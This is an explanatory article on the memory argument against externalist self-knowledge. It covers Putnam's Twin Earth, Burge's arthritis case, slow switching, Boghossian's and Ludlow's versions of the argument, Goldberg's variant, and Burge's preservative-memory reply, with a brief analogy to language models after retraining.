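# The memory argument against externalist self-knowledge and the preservative-memory reply

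## Background: thoughts that depend on surroundings, and a thinker who is moved unawares

Externalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The content is what the person is thinking, the part that follows "that" in a report such as "Oscar thinks that water is wet." If externalism is true, two people could match in every detail from the skin inwards and still think different things. Descartes apparently assumed the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), he believed that he could suspend all judgement about the world around him and still know what he was thinking.

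If externalism is true, it is harder to explain how people know their own thoughts, especially thoughts they had some time ago. Suppose someone moves, without noticing, to a place where the same words express different thoughts. Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that this person cannot later know what they used to think, and therefore never knew it (the memory argument). Tyler Burge replied that memory keeps the content of the earlier thought (preservative memory). Both philosophers start from the same few thought experiments.

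### Twin Earth, arthritis and chicory

Hilary Putnam published the best known of these in the 1970s. He imagined a remote planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in everything except one liquid. What fills the lakes and runs from the taps there looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. Philosophers call it twater. Oscar lives on Earth and his exact double, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. (Human bodies consist mostly of water, so the doubles could not really be exact. The story asks readers to overlook this.)

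Putnam set the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even then, he claimed, Oscar's word "water" referred to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, his reason is that the word has a hidden element of pointing. Speakers attach "water" to the liquid around them, and it then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature, whether or not anyone has discovered that nature. If a word's meaning determines what it refers to, the two Oscars mean different things by "water", although nothing inside them differs. Colin McGinn and Burge extended the point from words to thoughts, so that Oscar thinks that water is wet while Twin Oscar thinks that twater is wet.

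In Burge's 1979 example, a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because English speakers use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines a physical double who grew up among people whose word "arthritis" also covers an ailment of the muscles. The double makes no mistake when he says the same thing. Burge concludes that the double lacks the concept of arthritis and has a different one, which philosophers call tharthritis. This difference in concepts comes entirely from how other people use the word. Burge thought that similar examples could be built with colour adjectives, verbs, names of artefacts and almost any other kind of word.

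American and British English swap the names "chicory" and "endive", so the plant an American calls chicory is the one a Briton calls endive, and vice versa. The two leaves look and taste the same to an untrained person. An American and a Briton who know nothing about salad could therefore be alike inside in every way that matters, yet be praising different plants when each says that chicory is delicious. Peter Ludlow brought this example into the debate in 1995. It has an advantage over Twin Earth because people do move between America and Britain, and they can do so without learning that the names are swapped.

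Not every philosopher accepts externalism. Some, including Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, reply that Burge's patient misunderstands "arthritis" so badly that he has a notion of his own, which his double shares. Others accept that surroundings fix one kind of content but add a second, "narrow" kind that depends on the thinker alone. The dispute is still open, but the puzzle about self-knowledge concerns only what follows if the externalists are right.

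### Knowledge from the armchair

To know something "from the armchair" is to know it without investigating the world. Introspection, or noticing what is on one's mind, counts as an armchair method, and people seem to know many of their own thoughts this way. Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) gives the example of someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, and who immediately knows that they thought this. They could not have worked it out by watching their own behaviour, because the thought has not yet had time to affect their behaviour.

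Such knowledge need not be infallible or complete. People deceive themselves, and they have beliefs they are unaware of. But it seems undeniable that each person has a way of finding out about their own thoughts that nobody else can use. Oscar normally does not have to infer what he thinks from what he says and does, as an observer would.

Externalism appears to close off that route. Boghossian imagines a currency in which all coins have the same metal, size and design, and a coin's value depends only on which mint struck it. You could not learn what such a coin is worth by looking at it. If the content of a thought likewise depends on the thinker's relations to lakes, taps and other speakers, it is hard to see how looking inward could reveal it. Oscar would have to test the liquid around him chemically to find out whether it is water or twater.

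Rejecting externalism may not be enough to escape the problem. Boghossian points out that on the main rival accounts of the time, a thought has its content because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Nobody can discover a thing's causal role by inspecting it once, either. He treats the matter as a paradox and says he does not seriously suppose that people fail to know their own minds.

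He also concedes that arguing directly from externalism to ignorance is too quick. Someone can know by looking that they are holding a dime without being able to tell a dime from every conceivable counterfeit. Ordinary knowledge requires a person to exclude only the *relevant* alternatives, the ones that are live possibilities in the circumstances. Twater is not a relevant alternative for a man who has spent his life on Earth, and it becomes one only if someone moves him to Twin Earth.

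### Slow switching

Burge's 1988 paper *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* describes a thinker who is unknowingly moved between look-alike environments and stays in the new one long enough to form new concepts. Philosophers now call this slow switching. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote Burge as saying that the thinker "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

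Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, tells the story in detail. One night, while Oscar sleeps, someone carries him to Twin Earth. He wakes in a room just like his own, goes to the tap, points at what comes out and says "That's water". This is false, because his word and his thought are still about the liquid he grew up with, and there is none of it in the glass. He stays for several years, drinking twater, washing in it, and talking about it with neighbours who call it "water". By then he has acquired their concept, so when he points at the tap and says "That's water", he speaks the truth. What he means has changed without any change in how things look or feel to him.

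| Moment | Where Oscar is | What he means by "water" when he points at a glass | Is "That's water" true of the glass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1, before the move | Earth | water | Yes |
| The first morning after the move | Twin Earth | water | No |
| t2, several years later | Twin Earth | twater | Yes |

The switch counts as slow because of the gap between the first morning and t2. Only Oscar's location changes overnight. His concepts change later, as he builds up a history with the new liquid and the new neighbours.

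At t2 Oscar does not know that any of this has happened. If someone asked him whether he used to have thoughts about a different water-like liquid, he would say no, and he would be wrong. He may remember the kitchen he stood in on Earth, the glass and the weather, so his mistake does not look like ordinary forgetfulness.

Many philosophers reply that real people are never, or hardly ever, switched in this way, so Oscar's problem need not arise for us. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, others have argued that switching is fairly common, especially if one accepts Burge's point that content depends on how other people use words. An American who settles in London and talks about "chicory" with the locals for long enough goes through the same stages as Oscar without leaving Earth. Ludlow adds words such as "pragmatism", which different circles of philosophers use for different doctrines.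 A reader who moves from one circle to another may never notice the change.

### Judgements that make themselves true

Burge introduced the switch to show that it does not undermine externalism. His answer rests on a special kind of judgement, modelled on Descartes's "I think". An example is "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nobody can make this judgement without thinking the thought that water is wet, because that thought is part of it, so making the judgement is enough to make it true. Burge calls this basic self-knowledge, and such judgements are generally known as self-verifying.

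These judgements remain true after the switch. At t1 Oscar's surroundings give the inner thought its content, that water is wet. The judgement contains that thought, so it cannot attribute any other content to him. At t2 he uses the same words while looking at a glass of twater. His surroundings now give the inner thought a different content, which the judgement also contains, so he correctly judges that he is thinking that twater is wet. *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (Kraay 2002) quotes Burge's description of the judgement as "logically locked" onto the content it contains.

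Oscar therefore doesn't need to know any chemistry to be right about what he is presently thinking. Burge compares this to perception, where people know things by sight without first checking the conditions that make sight reliable. The comparison is limited, because a perceiver can mistake one object for another, while a self-verifying judgement has no separate object to mistake.

"Thinking" here means only having the content in mind, whether or not one believes it. Being right about each thought as it occurs also does not enable Oscar to tell, without investigating the world, whether a thought from t1 and a thought from t2 have the same content. That further ability is called comparative knowledge, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually hold that externalists should admit he lacks it.

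Boghossian objects that this guarantee covers rather little of self-knowledge. I can judge that I believe that writing requires concentration without believing it, and the judgement does not make itself true. The same is true of judgements about my desires and fears. Even when I judge only that I am thinking something, the guarantee holds only while the judgement and the thought are simultaneous. The truth of the judgement "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" depends on what I thought a moment ago, and no judgement I make now can bring that about. Yet Boghossian says that the central case of self-knowledge is knowing what a thought was straight after it occurs.

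Even a second's delay removes the guarantee that self-verification provides, and Oscar at t2 is looking back over years. Suppose he judges, "Back then I was thinking that water is wet". The thought contained in this judgement is one he is having now, with whatever content his present concepts give it, but an event at t1 would make the judgement true. In the present-tense case, the judgement contained the same thought it reported, so there was no second content that could differ. Here there are two thoughts, and Oscar changed planets between them, so their contents may well differ. If he knows at t2 what he was thinking at t1, something other than self-verification has to explain how, and memory is the obvious candidate.

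### What the switch leaves behind

What memory can do for Oscar depends partly on what happens to his old concept, which the story leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes two possibilities, using Sven Bernecker's names for them. In *concept replacement*, the new concept replaces the old one, so Oscar at t2 has the concept of twater and, like Twin Oscar, cannot think that water is wet. In *concept addition*, he gains the concept of twater and keeps the concept of water, although he cannot tell that he has two. His word "water" then becomes ambiguous, and may express the old concept when he reminisces about his childhood on Earth and the new one when he orders a glass of "water" on Twin Earth.

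Boghossian described both versions in 1989, for a thinker who shuttles back and forth between the planets several times. He found addition perfectly coherent and "a lot more interesting", but he used replacement in his own story because it was traditional and simpler. Later writers have disagreed about which version to adopt, and the choice affects what Oscar's difficulty is at t2. Under replacement he can't even frame his old thought, whereas under addition he can, but he may use the wrong concept when he tries to recall it.

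A similar question arises for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. What a model has learned from training is stored in its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds. While producing a response, it also uses its context, the text or stored internal states available to it at that moment. Retraining, which is any further training that changes the weights of a model already in use, may change how the model uses a word without leaving a record of the change in the context. If such a system has thoughts at all, can it know after retraining what it was thinking before?

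## Boghossian's argument that the thinker never knew

Boghossian makes the memory argument against Burge in only a few paragraphs near the end of *Content and Self-Knowledge*. Most of the paper examines how someone could know their own thoughts, and Boghossian finds three ways. They could infer their thoughts from other things they know, observe them by looking inward, or know them "on the basis of nothing", by which he means without any evidence from experience. He argues that none of these will work if the content of a thought depends on the thought's relations to other things.

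### Knowing a thought without evidence

People must know some of their thoughts without inferring them. Suppose Oscar infers that he believes it will rain from the fact that he believes the barometer is falling. He must already know that he has the belief about the barometer. If he inferred that from a third belief, he must already have known about the third, and so on without end. Observation cannot supply this knowledge either, because looking inward cannot reveal a thought's content, just as looking at one of Boghossian's identical coins cannot reveal its value.

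Boghossian's example of knowledge without evidence is the judgement "I am here now". Anyone who makes this judgement is right, and needs no evidence for it. Boghossian calls such judgements "cognitively insubstantial", because getting them right is no achievement. Burge's self-verifying judgements would be of this kind.

Boghossian doubts that self-knowledge in general works like this. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults describe theirs better than children do, and everyone sometimes gets them wrong, as one would expect if self-knowledge took some effort. But Burge needs only a few cases, because if Oscar can know even one thought in this way although his surroundings fix its content, then externalism is compatible with knowing one's thoughts directly. Boghossian recognizes this and uses the memory argument to deny even those few cases.

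### From tomorrow's ignorance to today's

Burge himself had brought up memory in 1988. He wrote that a thinker who learns that someone has been moving him between planets may ask whether he was thinking yesterday about water or about twater, and not know the answer. Burge did not think this cast doubt on what the thinker knew yesterday, and he set the matter aside, remarking that such questions about memory "require a more complex story".

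Boghossian found it puzzling that, on Burge's account, Oscar knows today what he is thinking today but will not know tomorrow what he was thinking today. (*Deference and Self-Knowledge* notes that concepts take much longer than a day to change, but that this makes no difference to the general point.) Tomorrow Oscar will be able to make self-verifying judgements only about tomorrow's thoughts, and Boghossian sees no other way for him to know today's thought without inference. To infer it, Oscar would have to find out which planet he had been on and for how long.

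Boghossian then appeals to what he calls "a platitude about memory and knowledge". If Oscar knows something at t1, and at t2 he remembers everything he knew at t1, then he still knows it at t2. Boghossian says this leaves only two explanations of why Oscar doesn't know at t2: he has forgotten, or he never knew. He thinks forgetting is beside the point. It would be strange if thoughts whose content depends on the surroundings were easy to know but hard to remember, and he thinks he may simply stipulate that Oscar's memory has not failed. He concludes that Oscar never knew.

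A different case shows why this conclusion is tempting. A hiker lost in fog thinks "I am here", and she is right. The next day she can't say where she was. She has forgotten nothing, so she didn't know where she was yesterday either, even though her thought was bound to be true. The example is not Boghossian's, and he is willing to count "I am here now" as knowledge of a sort, but he has a similar suspicion about Oscar. Oscar's judgement is sure to be right because of how he makes it, but this may not amount to knowing which thought he is having.

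### Ludlow's four steps

Peter Ludlow put the argument into numbered form in 1995, and most later writers discuss it that way. Adapted slightly from Kraay, who quotes it, it runs as follows, with S for any thinker in Oscar's position:

1. If S forgets nothing, S knows at t2 what S knew at t1.
2. S forgets nothing.
3. S does not know at t2 that P.
4. So S did not know at t1 that P.

P has to be a fact about S's thinking, for example that S was thinking at t1 that water is wet. It can't just be the fact that water is wet, because whether Oscar still knows that doesn't show whether he knew what he was thinking. Kraay points out that Ludlow himself uses an example of the wrong kind. P also has to specify a time, because "I am thinking that water is wet" expresses a different claim each time someone thinks it. Without a specified time, there would be no single claim for Oscar to know at t1 and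 not at t2.

The argument is valid. Write F for "S forgets nothing between t1 and t2", K1 for "S knows P at t1" and K2 for "S knows P at t2". Then it has this form:

- (1) F → (K1 → K2)
- (2) F
- (3) not K2
- (4) therefore not K1

Premises (1) and (2) imply that if S knew P at t1, S still knows it at t2. But S does not know it at t2, by (3), so S did not know it at t1. Anyone who thinks Oscar knew what he was thinking must therefore reject at least one premise.

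Premise (1) looks like a truism about memory. Boghossian can stipulate premise (2) by choosing a thinker whose memory works properly. Slow switching is supposed to establish premise (3).

### Forgetting nothing and remembering everything

Premise (1) differs slightly from what Boghossian wrote. His platitude concerns a thinker who *remembers everything* he knew, whereas Ludlow's premise concerns one who *forgets nothing*. The lecture slides for MIT's *topics in philosophy of mind* (2005) also have a thinker who "hasn't forgotten anything". The argument has different weaknesses depending on which phrase we use, even though the two sound interchangeable.

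On the usual view, remembering that something is so means knowing it, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Bernecker holds that people can remember something without knowing it. If the usual view is right, premise (1), as Boghossian words it, is true almost by definition, because it amounts to saying that whoever still knows everything he knew still knows it.

The difficulty moves to premise (2), which now has to be the claim that at t2 Oscar remembers everything he knew at t1. By premise (3), he does not know at t2 what he was thinking at t1, so he does not remember it. Premise (2) can then be true only if he never knew what he was thinking, which is the conclusion. Someone who believes that Oscar did know at t1 will naturally reject premise (2), and Boghossian can't simply stipulate that it is true.

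Suppose someone argues that there is no chair in a room because a man can see everything in the room and he cannot see a chair. The reasoning is valid, but how did they know he could see everything in the room without already checking for chairs? They could fairly stipulate that he has perfect eyesight, but he could still fail to see a chair if the light were off.

"Forgets nothing" is more like "perfect eyesight" in that it describes how well a faculty works. Nothing has gone wrong in Oscar's brain, and he would do as well as anyone on a memory test, so premise (2) is easy to grant. The argument then depends on premise (1), which implies that forgetting is the only way to lose knowledge. The objection in the MIT slides is that the thinker might have a perfectly good memory "by usual standards" and still have lost some information, whether or not we call that forgetting.

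Boghossian states the platitude in terms of remembering everything, but a few lines later he says that either the thinker has forgotten or he never knew. To get from one to the other, he has to assume that anyone who fails to remember something has forgotten it. He also says that he should be able to rule out "memory failure" by stipulation, and that term covers more than ordinary forgetting. Anthony Brueckner objected to a stipulation of this broader sort in 1997. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his point, we cannot stipulate both that Oscar meets every condition for knowing his old thought by memory and that someone switches him, because the switch itself may prevent him from meeting those conditions.

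Perhaps Boghossian did not intend a strict proof. He introduces his conclusion with "I venture to suggest", and he ends by asking what other reason there could be for Oscar's ignorance at t2. If so, he is challenging externalists to explain that ignorance without saying that Oscar forgot or never knew. Ludlow's numbered version obscures this. An externalist who exposes a gap between the two wordings has shown that the proof fails, but still has to explain what happened to Oscar's knowledge between t1 and t2.

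### Why Oscar does not know at t2

Premise (3) looks the safest of the three, but there are two quite different reasons to believe it, and which one applies depends on what has happened to Oscar's old concept.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reasoning behind the premise is that under concept replacement Oscar can no longer think that water is wet. He therefore cannot think that he once thought it, and nobody knows what they cannot think. Kraay likewise says that at t2 Oscar can make no judgement about the old thought, self-verifying or otherwise.

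Under concept addition, Oscar can still think his old thought but can't tell which of two thoughts he had. If someone tells him about the switches, he may wonder whether he was thinking about water or twater, and find nothing in his memory to settle it.

Boghossian's story assumes that Oscar's new concept replaces his old one, but in the memory argument he does not give the loss of the old concept as his reason. He says that Oscar would need to discover where he had been living, and he asks why Oscar does not know whether yesterday's thought was a water thought or a twater thought. Someone with only one of the two concepts could not ask himself that question. Boghossian may be asking it on Oscar's behalf, but the ignorance he describes is more like that of a thinker who has both concepts and can't tell which one he used.

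He probably did not think much depended on this. Earlier in the paper he argues that a switched thinker must be able to rule out having the twin thought. In a note he considers the objection that, under replacement, the thinker cannot frame that possibility. He replies that someone who has never heard of counterfeit money may still fail to know that he is holding a dime if enough counterfeits are around. He adds that anyone still worried can retell the story so that the thinker has both concepts.

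The choice matters in the memory argument, though. If Oscar has lost his old concept since t1, he cannot know his old thought at t2. But this loss could explain his ignorance at t2 even if he knew at t1 what he was thinking. Kraay accepts this as an effective answer to premise (1). On this answer, Oscar has not forgotten his thought, but fails to know it because his stock of concepts has changed. Kraay nevertheless dislikes the answer because it means that nobody who has lost a concept can ever remember the thoughts that involved it.

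If Oscar has kept the old concept, it is harder to say what he has lost, so premises (1) and (2) look stronger, but premise (3) is open to question. Suppose he recalls his kitchen on Earth and judges, using his old concept, that he was thinking that water is wet. His judgement is true, and he makes it because he had that thought. He could not say whether the thought was the same as one he had this morning about the liquid in his glass, but this may show only that he lacks comparative knowledge. Burge's reply takes this line. No version of the story makes all three premises easy to accept together.

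In another note, Boghossian raises a separate difficulty for concept addition. If Oscar has both concepts, something has to determine which of them a given thought involves. His location at the time is not enough, since a brief visit to another planet does not change what anyone means. The thought's role in his reasoning, its wording and how it feels to him do not determine it either, because these are the same for both concepts. Boghossian had no answer to this, but an externalist needs one to say that Oscar uses his old concept when he recalls his kitchen.

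### What Boghossian concludes

Boghossian concludes that self-verifying judgements are not knowledge, though he does not deny that they are true. Early in *Content and Self-Knowledge* he explains that by self-knowledge he means justified true belief, so an infallible judgement could still fail to be knowledge if it were not justified. Burge had said that a switched thinker's judgements about his present thoughts are "as fully justified as ever". Boghossian does not say what self-verifying judgements are if they aren't knowledge. He admits in a note that a proper discussion would have to explain this, but says he lacks the space.

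Other critics have raised similar doubts without relying on memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Brueckner questioned whether a judgement must be knowledge just because it cannot be false. Some have suggested that a switched thinker does not understand his own thoughts well enough to know them.

Boghossian's paper as a whole reaches a stronger conclusion. Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, points out that philosophers who see a conflict between externalism and self-knowledge usually say that externalism rules out *direct* knowledge of one's thoughts. Boghossian argues that it rules out knowing them at all, because anyone who inferred what they were thinking would have to start from some thought they already knew they had.

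Boghossian treats this result as a paradox rather than accepting it. He thinks people could not give up their belief in self-knowledge without also giving up other ideas about themselves that presuppose it, such as the idea of doing something intentionally. He ends the paper "confident that one of the options will work", although he cannot say which. In 2008, in the introduction to his collected papers, he wrote that we still have no satisfactory understanding of how people could know their own minds if externalism is true. Littlejohn complains, with some justice, that Boghossian does not explain what is wrong with the proposals other philosophers had made in the meantime.

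### Whether the argument proves too much

According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Boghossian's argument "seems to prove too much". At t1, before his first journey, Oscar has drunk the same water and talked to the same people as a neighbour who will stay on Earth all her life. If the argument is sound, Oscar does not know at t1 what he is thinking. Then either his neighbour doesn't know what she is thinking, or what people know about their thoughts today depends on whether someone will kidnap them later. It is hard to believe that a journey next year could affect how well Oscar knows his mind now.

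Boghossian could reply that his thinker has already been back and forth several times, so the twin thought is a live possibility for him before t1. But the argument would then apply only to people with an unusual history. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Ted Warfield with a related criticism of arguments from slow switching: even if a switched thinker lacks self-knowledge, this shows only that externalism does not guarantee self-knowledge in every situation, not that the two are incompatible. That would still be a significant result, because it would contradict Descartes.

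Henry Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, uses Boghossian's reasoning against philosophers who reject externalism. He supposes that Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert, accepts his doctor's correction. An externalist can say that Bert had the ordinary concept of arthritis all along and used it to form a false belief. The opponent of externalism typically says that Bert had a concept of his own, which also covered ailments of the thigh, and exchanged it for the ordinary one when the doctor corrected him. But if someone asked Bert whether he had recently been using a different arthritis-like concept, he would presumably say no. Since he has forgotten nothing, Boghossian's reasoning implies that, on this account, he never knew what he was thinking.

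Cases like Bert's would also be far more common than cases like Oscar's, because people are willing to let others correct their use of many words. Jackman thinks externalists are in a better position because they can at least explain Oscar's mistake about his thoughts by his ignorance of where he is. Bert isn't wrong about anything in his surroundings, so his mistake has no such explanation.

Bert's case differs from Oscar's, however, because Bert remembers saying that he had arthritis in his thigh and remembers the doctor correcting him. A little reflection might therefore be enough for him to work out that his concept had changed, if it had. Oscar could reflect for as long as he liked and never discover that he had moved.

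### Goldberg's version without memory

The argument may not need its troublesome premises about memory. In 1990 Brueckner set out a version without them, which Jackman quotes. If I know that I am thinking that some water is dripping, I must also know that I am not thinking instead that some twater is dripping. But I don't know that, because on Twin Earth everything would seem to me just as it does now. So I don't know that I am thinking that some water is dripping.

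The usual reply is that twater is not a relevant alternative for people who have never left Earth. Boghossian had already granted this, but it does not help a thinker who has moved between the planets. Boghossian argued that the twin thought is a relevant alternative for that thinker even if he has no idea that Twin Earth exists, just as counterfeit coins are relevant for someone even if nobody has warned him about them.

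Falvey and Owens answered in 1994 that the comparison with coins does not hold for self-verifying judgements. A man who picks up a counterfeit will wrongly believe that he has a dime. But if Oscar had been thinking about twater instead of water, his judgement about his thought would also have been about twater, and it would have been correct. It is therefore not obvious that he has to rule out that alternative.

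Sanford Goldberg's version, which he developed from 1997 onwards, gives Oscar more information. Suppose that at a later time, t3, someone tells Oscar about the switches. He then says, "I am thinking that water is scrumptious." He now realises that these words could express a thought about water or one about twater, and that both are live possibilities. He cannot tell by reflection alone which thought they express.

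Goldberg adds a general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of knowing identification. If someone recognises that their assertion or belief has more than one relevant interpretation but has no basis for choosing between them, they do not know its content. It follows that Oscar does not know what he is thinking even while he is thinking it. The argument does not involve an earlier thought, so it does not depend on what counts as forgetting or where a recollection gets its content.

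Brueckner replied in 1999 that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge. Oscar can't tell by reflection alone whether he is having a water thought or a twater thought, but many externalists had already conceded that. He may still know that he is thinking that water is scrumptious. His judgment that he is thinking this uses the same concept as the thought itself, and it is correct. Goldberg countered that comparative knowledge can't be set aside so easily here. Philosophers allow people to ignore far-fetched alternatives because they are not relevant, but Oscar has been told that the twater alternative is relevant. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

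Goldberg and Brueckner disagree about whether you can know what you are thinking when you can't say which of two thoughts it is. If a woman recognises her friend Tom at the door and then learns that his identical twin is in town, she no longer knows just by looking that the man is Tom. This seems to favour Goldberg. But she might be mistaken about the man, whereas Oscar cannot be mistaken when he judges that he is thinking that water is scrumptious. So Brueckner has a point, though he preserves rather little for Oscar, who can report his thought correctly but only in words that he knows he might be misinterpreting.

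Leaving out memory also puts the sceptic at a disadvantage. While Oscar is judging his present thought, Brueckner can reply that the judgement verifies itself. When Oscar judges what he thought at t1, the judgement no longer verifies itself, and he could wrongly judge that he had the twin thought. Boghossian's version is more complicated than Goldberg's, but it concerns the case in which the externalist has fewer replies available.

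Goldberg's version applies to people who recognise that they may have been switched, and he did not claim that it shows externalism to be incompatible with all armchair self-knowledge. This limited result is still awkward for anyone who shares Descartes's view that I can know what I am thinking even while I take seriously the idea that a demon is deceiving me about everything else.

Goldberg's later papers return to knowledge of past thoughts. Goldberg (2000), in *Externalism and authoritative knowledge of content*, uses a "recollection argument" to contend that even if externalists like Burge are right about how people ascribe thoughts to themselves, this does not show that externalism is compatible with knowledge of content. Goldberg (2005), in *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument*, by contrast, tries to answer Boghossian's original argument.

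### Which premise to reject

Externalists have rejected each of the three premises. Ludlow rejected premise (1) because he held that recollections take their content from the thinker's present surroundings. Bernecker defended a similar view in 1998. It is not entirely clear, though, that this is an objection to premise (1). Brueckner pointed out that if Oscar remembers at t2 what he was thinking at t1, then presumably he knows it, in which case the false premise is (3). Kraay agrees with Brueckner about Ludlow's original reply, but thinks that a later version counts against premise (1).

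Burge rejects premise (3), that Oscar does not know at t2 what he was thinking, because he thinks memory keeps the content of the old thought available. But if we stipulate that premise (3) is true, Burge can instead reject premise (2) and say that Oscar's memory has failed.

| Premise | Reason for rejecting it | Who gives this reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1) If S forgets nothing, S knows at t2 what S knew at t1 | People can lose knowledge in other ways than by forgetting | Brueckner, Burge |
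| (1), or perhaps (3) | Present surroundings fix the content of a recollection | Ludlow, Bernecker |
| (2) S forgets nothing | Someone who can no longer recall the old thought, because the concept has gone, has forgotten it | Brueckner |
| (3) S does not know the thought at t2 | Memory keeps the content of the old thought, even if S cannot compare it with a new one | Burge, Falvey and Owens |

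## Burge's reply: memory keeps the content of the earlier thought

Burge rejects premise (3), that Oscar does not know at t2 what he was thinking at t1. He relies on an account of memory that he first developed for mathematical proofs. In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) considers Descartes's view of long deductions. Descartes admitted that people make mistakes more easily in a long deduction than in grasping a simple truth, but he still thought that someone who deduces a result from evident premises knows it by proof. Burge agrees that such knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience, but he leaves aside Descartes's further claim that it is certain.

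Reliance on memory seems to threaten the view that long proofs can give a priori knowledge. Nobody can keep every step of a long proof in mind at once, so anyone who reaches the last line relies on memory for the earlier ones. People learn from experience how far they can trust their memories. If that experience is part of the justification for the last line, no long proof gives a priori knowledge.

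### Two ways of relying on memory

Suppose a student wants to show that if you square an odd number and subtract one, the result always divides by eight. She reasons in her head:

1. An odd number n has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4 × k × (k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k × (k + 1) is twice some whole number m.
4. So n² − 1 = 4 × 2m = 8m.

At step 4 she uses step 2 without repeating the reasoning that led her to it a minute ago. On Burge's account, her only reasons for step 4 are steps 2 and 3. Memory has kept step 2 available to her, along with her acceptance of it and whatever justification she had for it.

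Someone might think that she is really relying on a longer argument, with these lines between steps 2 and 3:

- I seem to remember working out that n² − 1 = 4 × k × (k + 1).
- When I seem to remember working something out, I am usually right.
- So n² − 1 is probably equal to 4 × k × (k + 1).

Here memory supplies evidence. The conclusion is now only probable, and it depends partly on the student's track record, which has nothing to do with odd numbers. Even with the extra lines, she still relies on memory in the first way, because she has to keep "I seem to remember working it out" in mind while she moves on to the next line. If that required a further premise about her memory, she would have to remember that premise too, and so on. At some point memory has to keep a step available without her arguing that it has.

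Memory does sometimes work as evidence. If the student forgets the proof and recalls only that her teacher wrote this formula on the board on Tuesday, she may infer that the formula is correct. Her premise is then about what happened on Tuesday, and she could be wrong about that.

Burge can accept that memory is fallible. If the student misremembers step 2, her proof will fail. But a proof on paper also fails if the ink fades, and it doesn't need a step stating that the ink has not faded. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) describes Burge's view as being that memory serves to "assure the proper working of other cognitive capacities over time", and that its reliability adds nothing to the justification of the beliefs it keeps.

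In later work, Burge distinguished purely preservative memory from two more familiar kinds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, these are remembering an experience from one's own perspective, such as blowing out the candles at a birthday party, and remembering a fact, such as that the United States repeatedly tried to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory keeps a content available for later use, along with the person's attitude to it and warrant for it. "Warrant" is Burge's general word for whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. The person need not be able to say what the warrant is, or even understand it.

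The claim about warrant is open to dispute. In *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*, McGrath notes that Burge extended it in 1997 from steps in an argument to retained beliefs in general, and offers a counterexample. Suppose you falsely believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son told you so, which was a poor reason to believe it. Years later you still hold the belief but have forgotten where you got it. If memory only preserves a belief's original rational status, you are still irrational to hold it. McGrath thinks you are now perfectly rational to keep it, because to you it seems just like the rest of what you know about ancient history.

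McGrath's objection seems good, but it concerns whether the belief is still reasonable, not its content. You go on believing something about Hannibal whether or not it is reasonable. Oscar's case also differs because nothing was wrong with how he formed his judgement at t1. Unless Boghossian can show otherwise, memory has no initial flaw to preserve.

### From the proof to the switch

Burge applied this account to slow switching in *Memory and Self-Knowledge* (1998). At t1, Oscar thinks that water is wet and judges that he is thinking it. His life on Earth gives both the thought and the judgement their content. The thinking leaves a trace in him that causes him to recall the thought at t2, after years on Twin Earth.

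The argument then depends on where the recollection gets its content. Burge answers, in a passage Kraay quotes, that "the memory content is fixed by the content of the thinking that it recalls". On this view, Oscar's surroundings on Twin Earth do not affect the content of the recollection. The view is still externalist, because that content depends on Oscar's surroundings at t1, through the thought he had there.

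Oscar also doesn't have to work out which thought he is recalling. Boghossian asks how Oscar could know whether the old thought was about water or twater, as if he had to identify its content after recalling it, and nothing in his memory would help him do that. But Oscar recalls thinking that water is wet, and the recollection already has that content. Similarly, the student in the middle of her proof remembers the equation itself, without first recalling that she proved something and then working out which equation it was.

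Oscar still could not tell this thought from its twin if asked to compare them. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens had argued in 1994 that a person can know the content of a thought without this comparative knowledge, and Burge's reply depends on the same distinction. If they are right, Oscar knows at t2 that he was thinking that water is wet, and premise (3) is false.

| When | What Oscar judges, in his own words | What gives "water" its content | Is the judgement true? |
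|---|---|---|---|
| t1, on Earth | "I am thinking that water is wet" | His life on Earth | Yes, he is thinking about water |
| t2, looking at a glass on Twin Earth | "I am thinking that water is wet" | His life on Twin Earth | Yes, he is thinking about twater |
| t2, recalling t1 | "I was thinking that water is wet" | The thinking at t1, and so his life on Earth | Yes, he was thinking about water |

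Burge has to assume that Oscar at t2 can use the old concept as well as the new one, and he says he always understood slow switching that way. He writes that being in the second environment does not "automatically prevent his retaining knowledge that he had before". Burge claims only that the move does not by itself take away what Oscar knew, so Oscar may still fail to remember it.

The comparison with the proof is imperfect, though, because memory has to do slightly more for Oscar than preserve a line of reasoning. The student retains an equation, and her proof doesn't depend on remembering that she thought of it. Oscar could likewise retain the belief that water is wet without knowing whether he was thinking so on a particular morning. To know what he was thinking, he needs to retain the judgement *about* his thought and change "I am thinking" to "I was thinking". The change of tense isn't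 a problem, because both judgements concern the same event.

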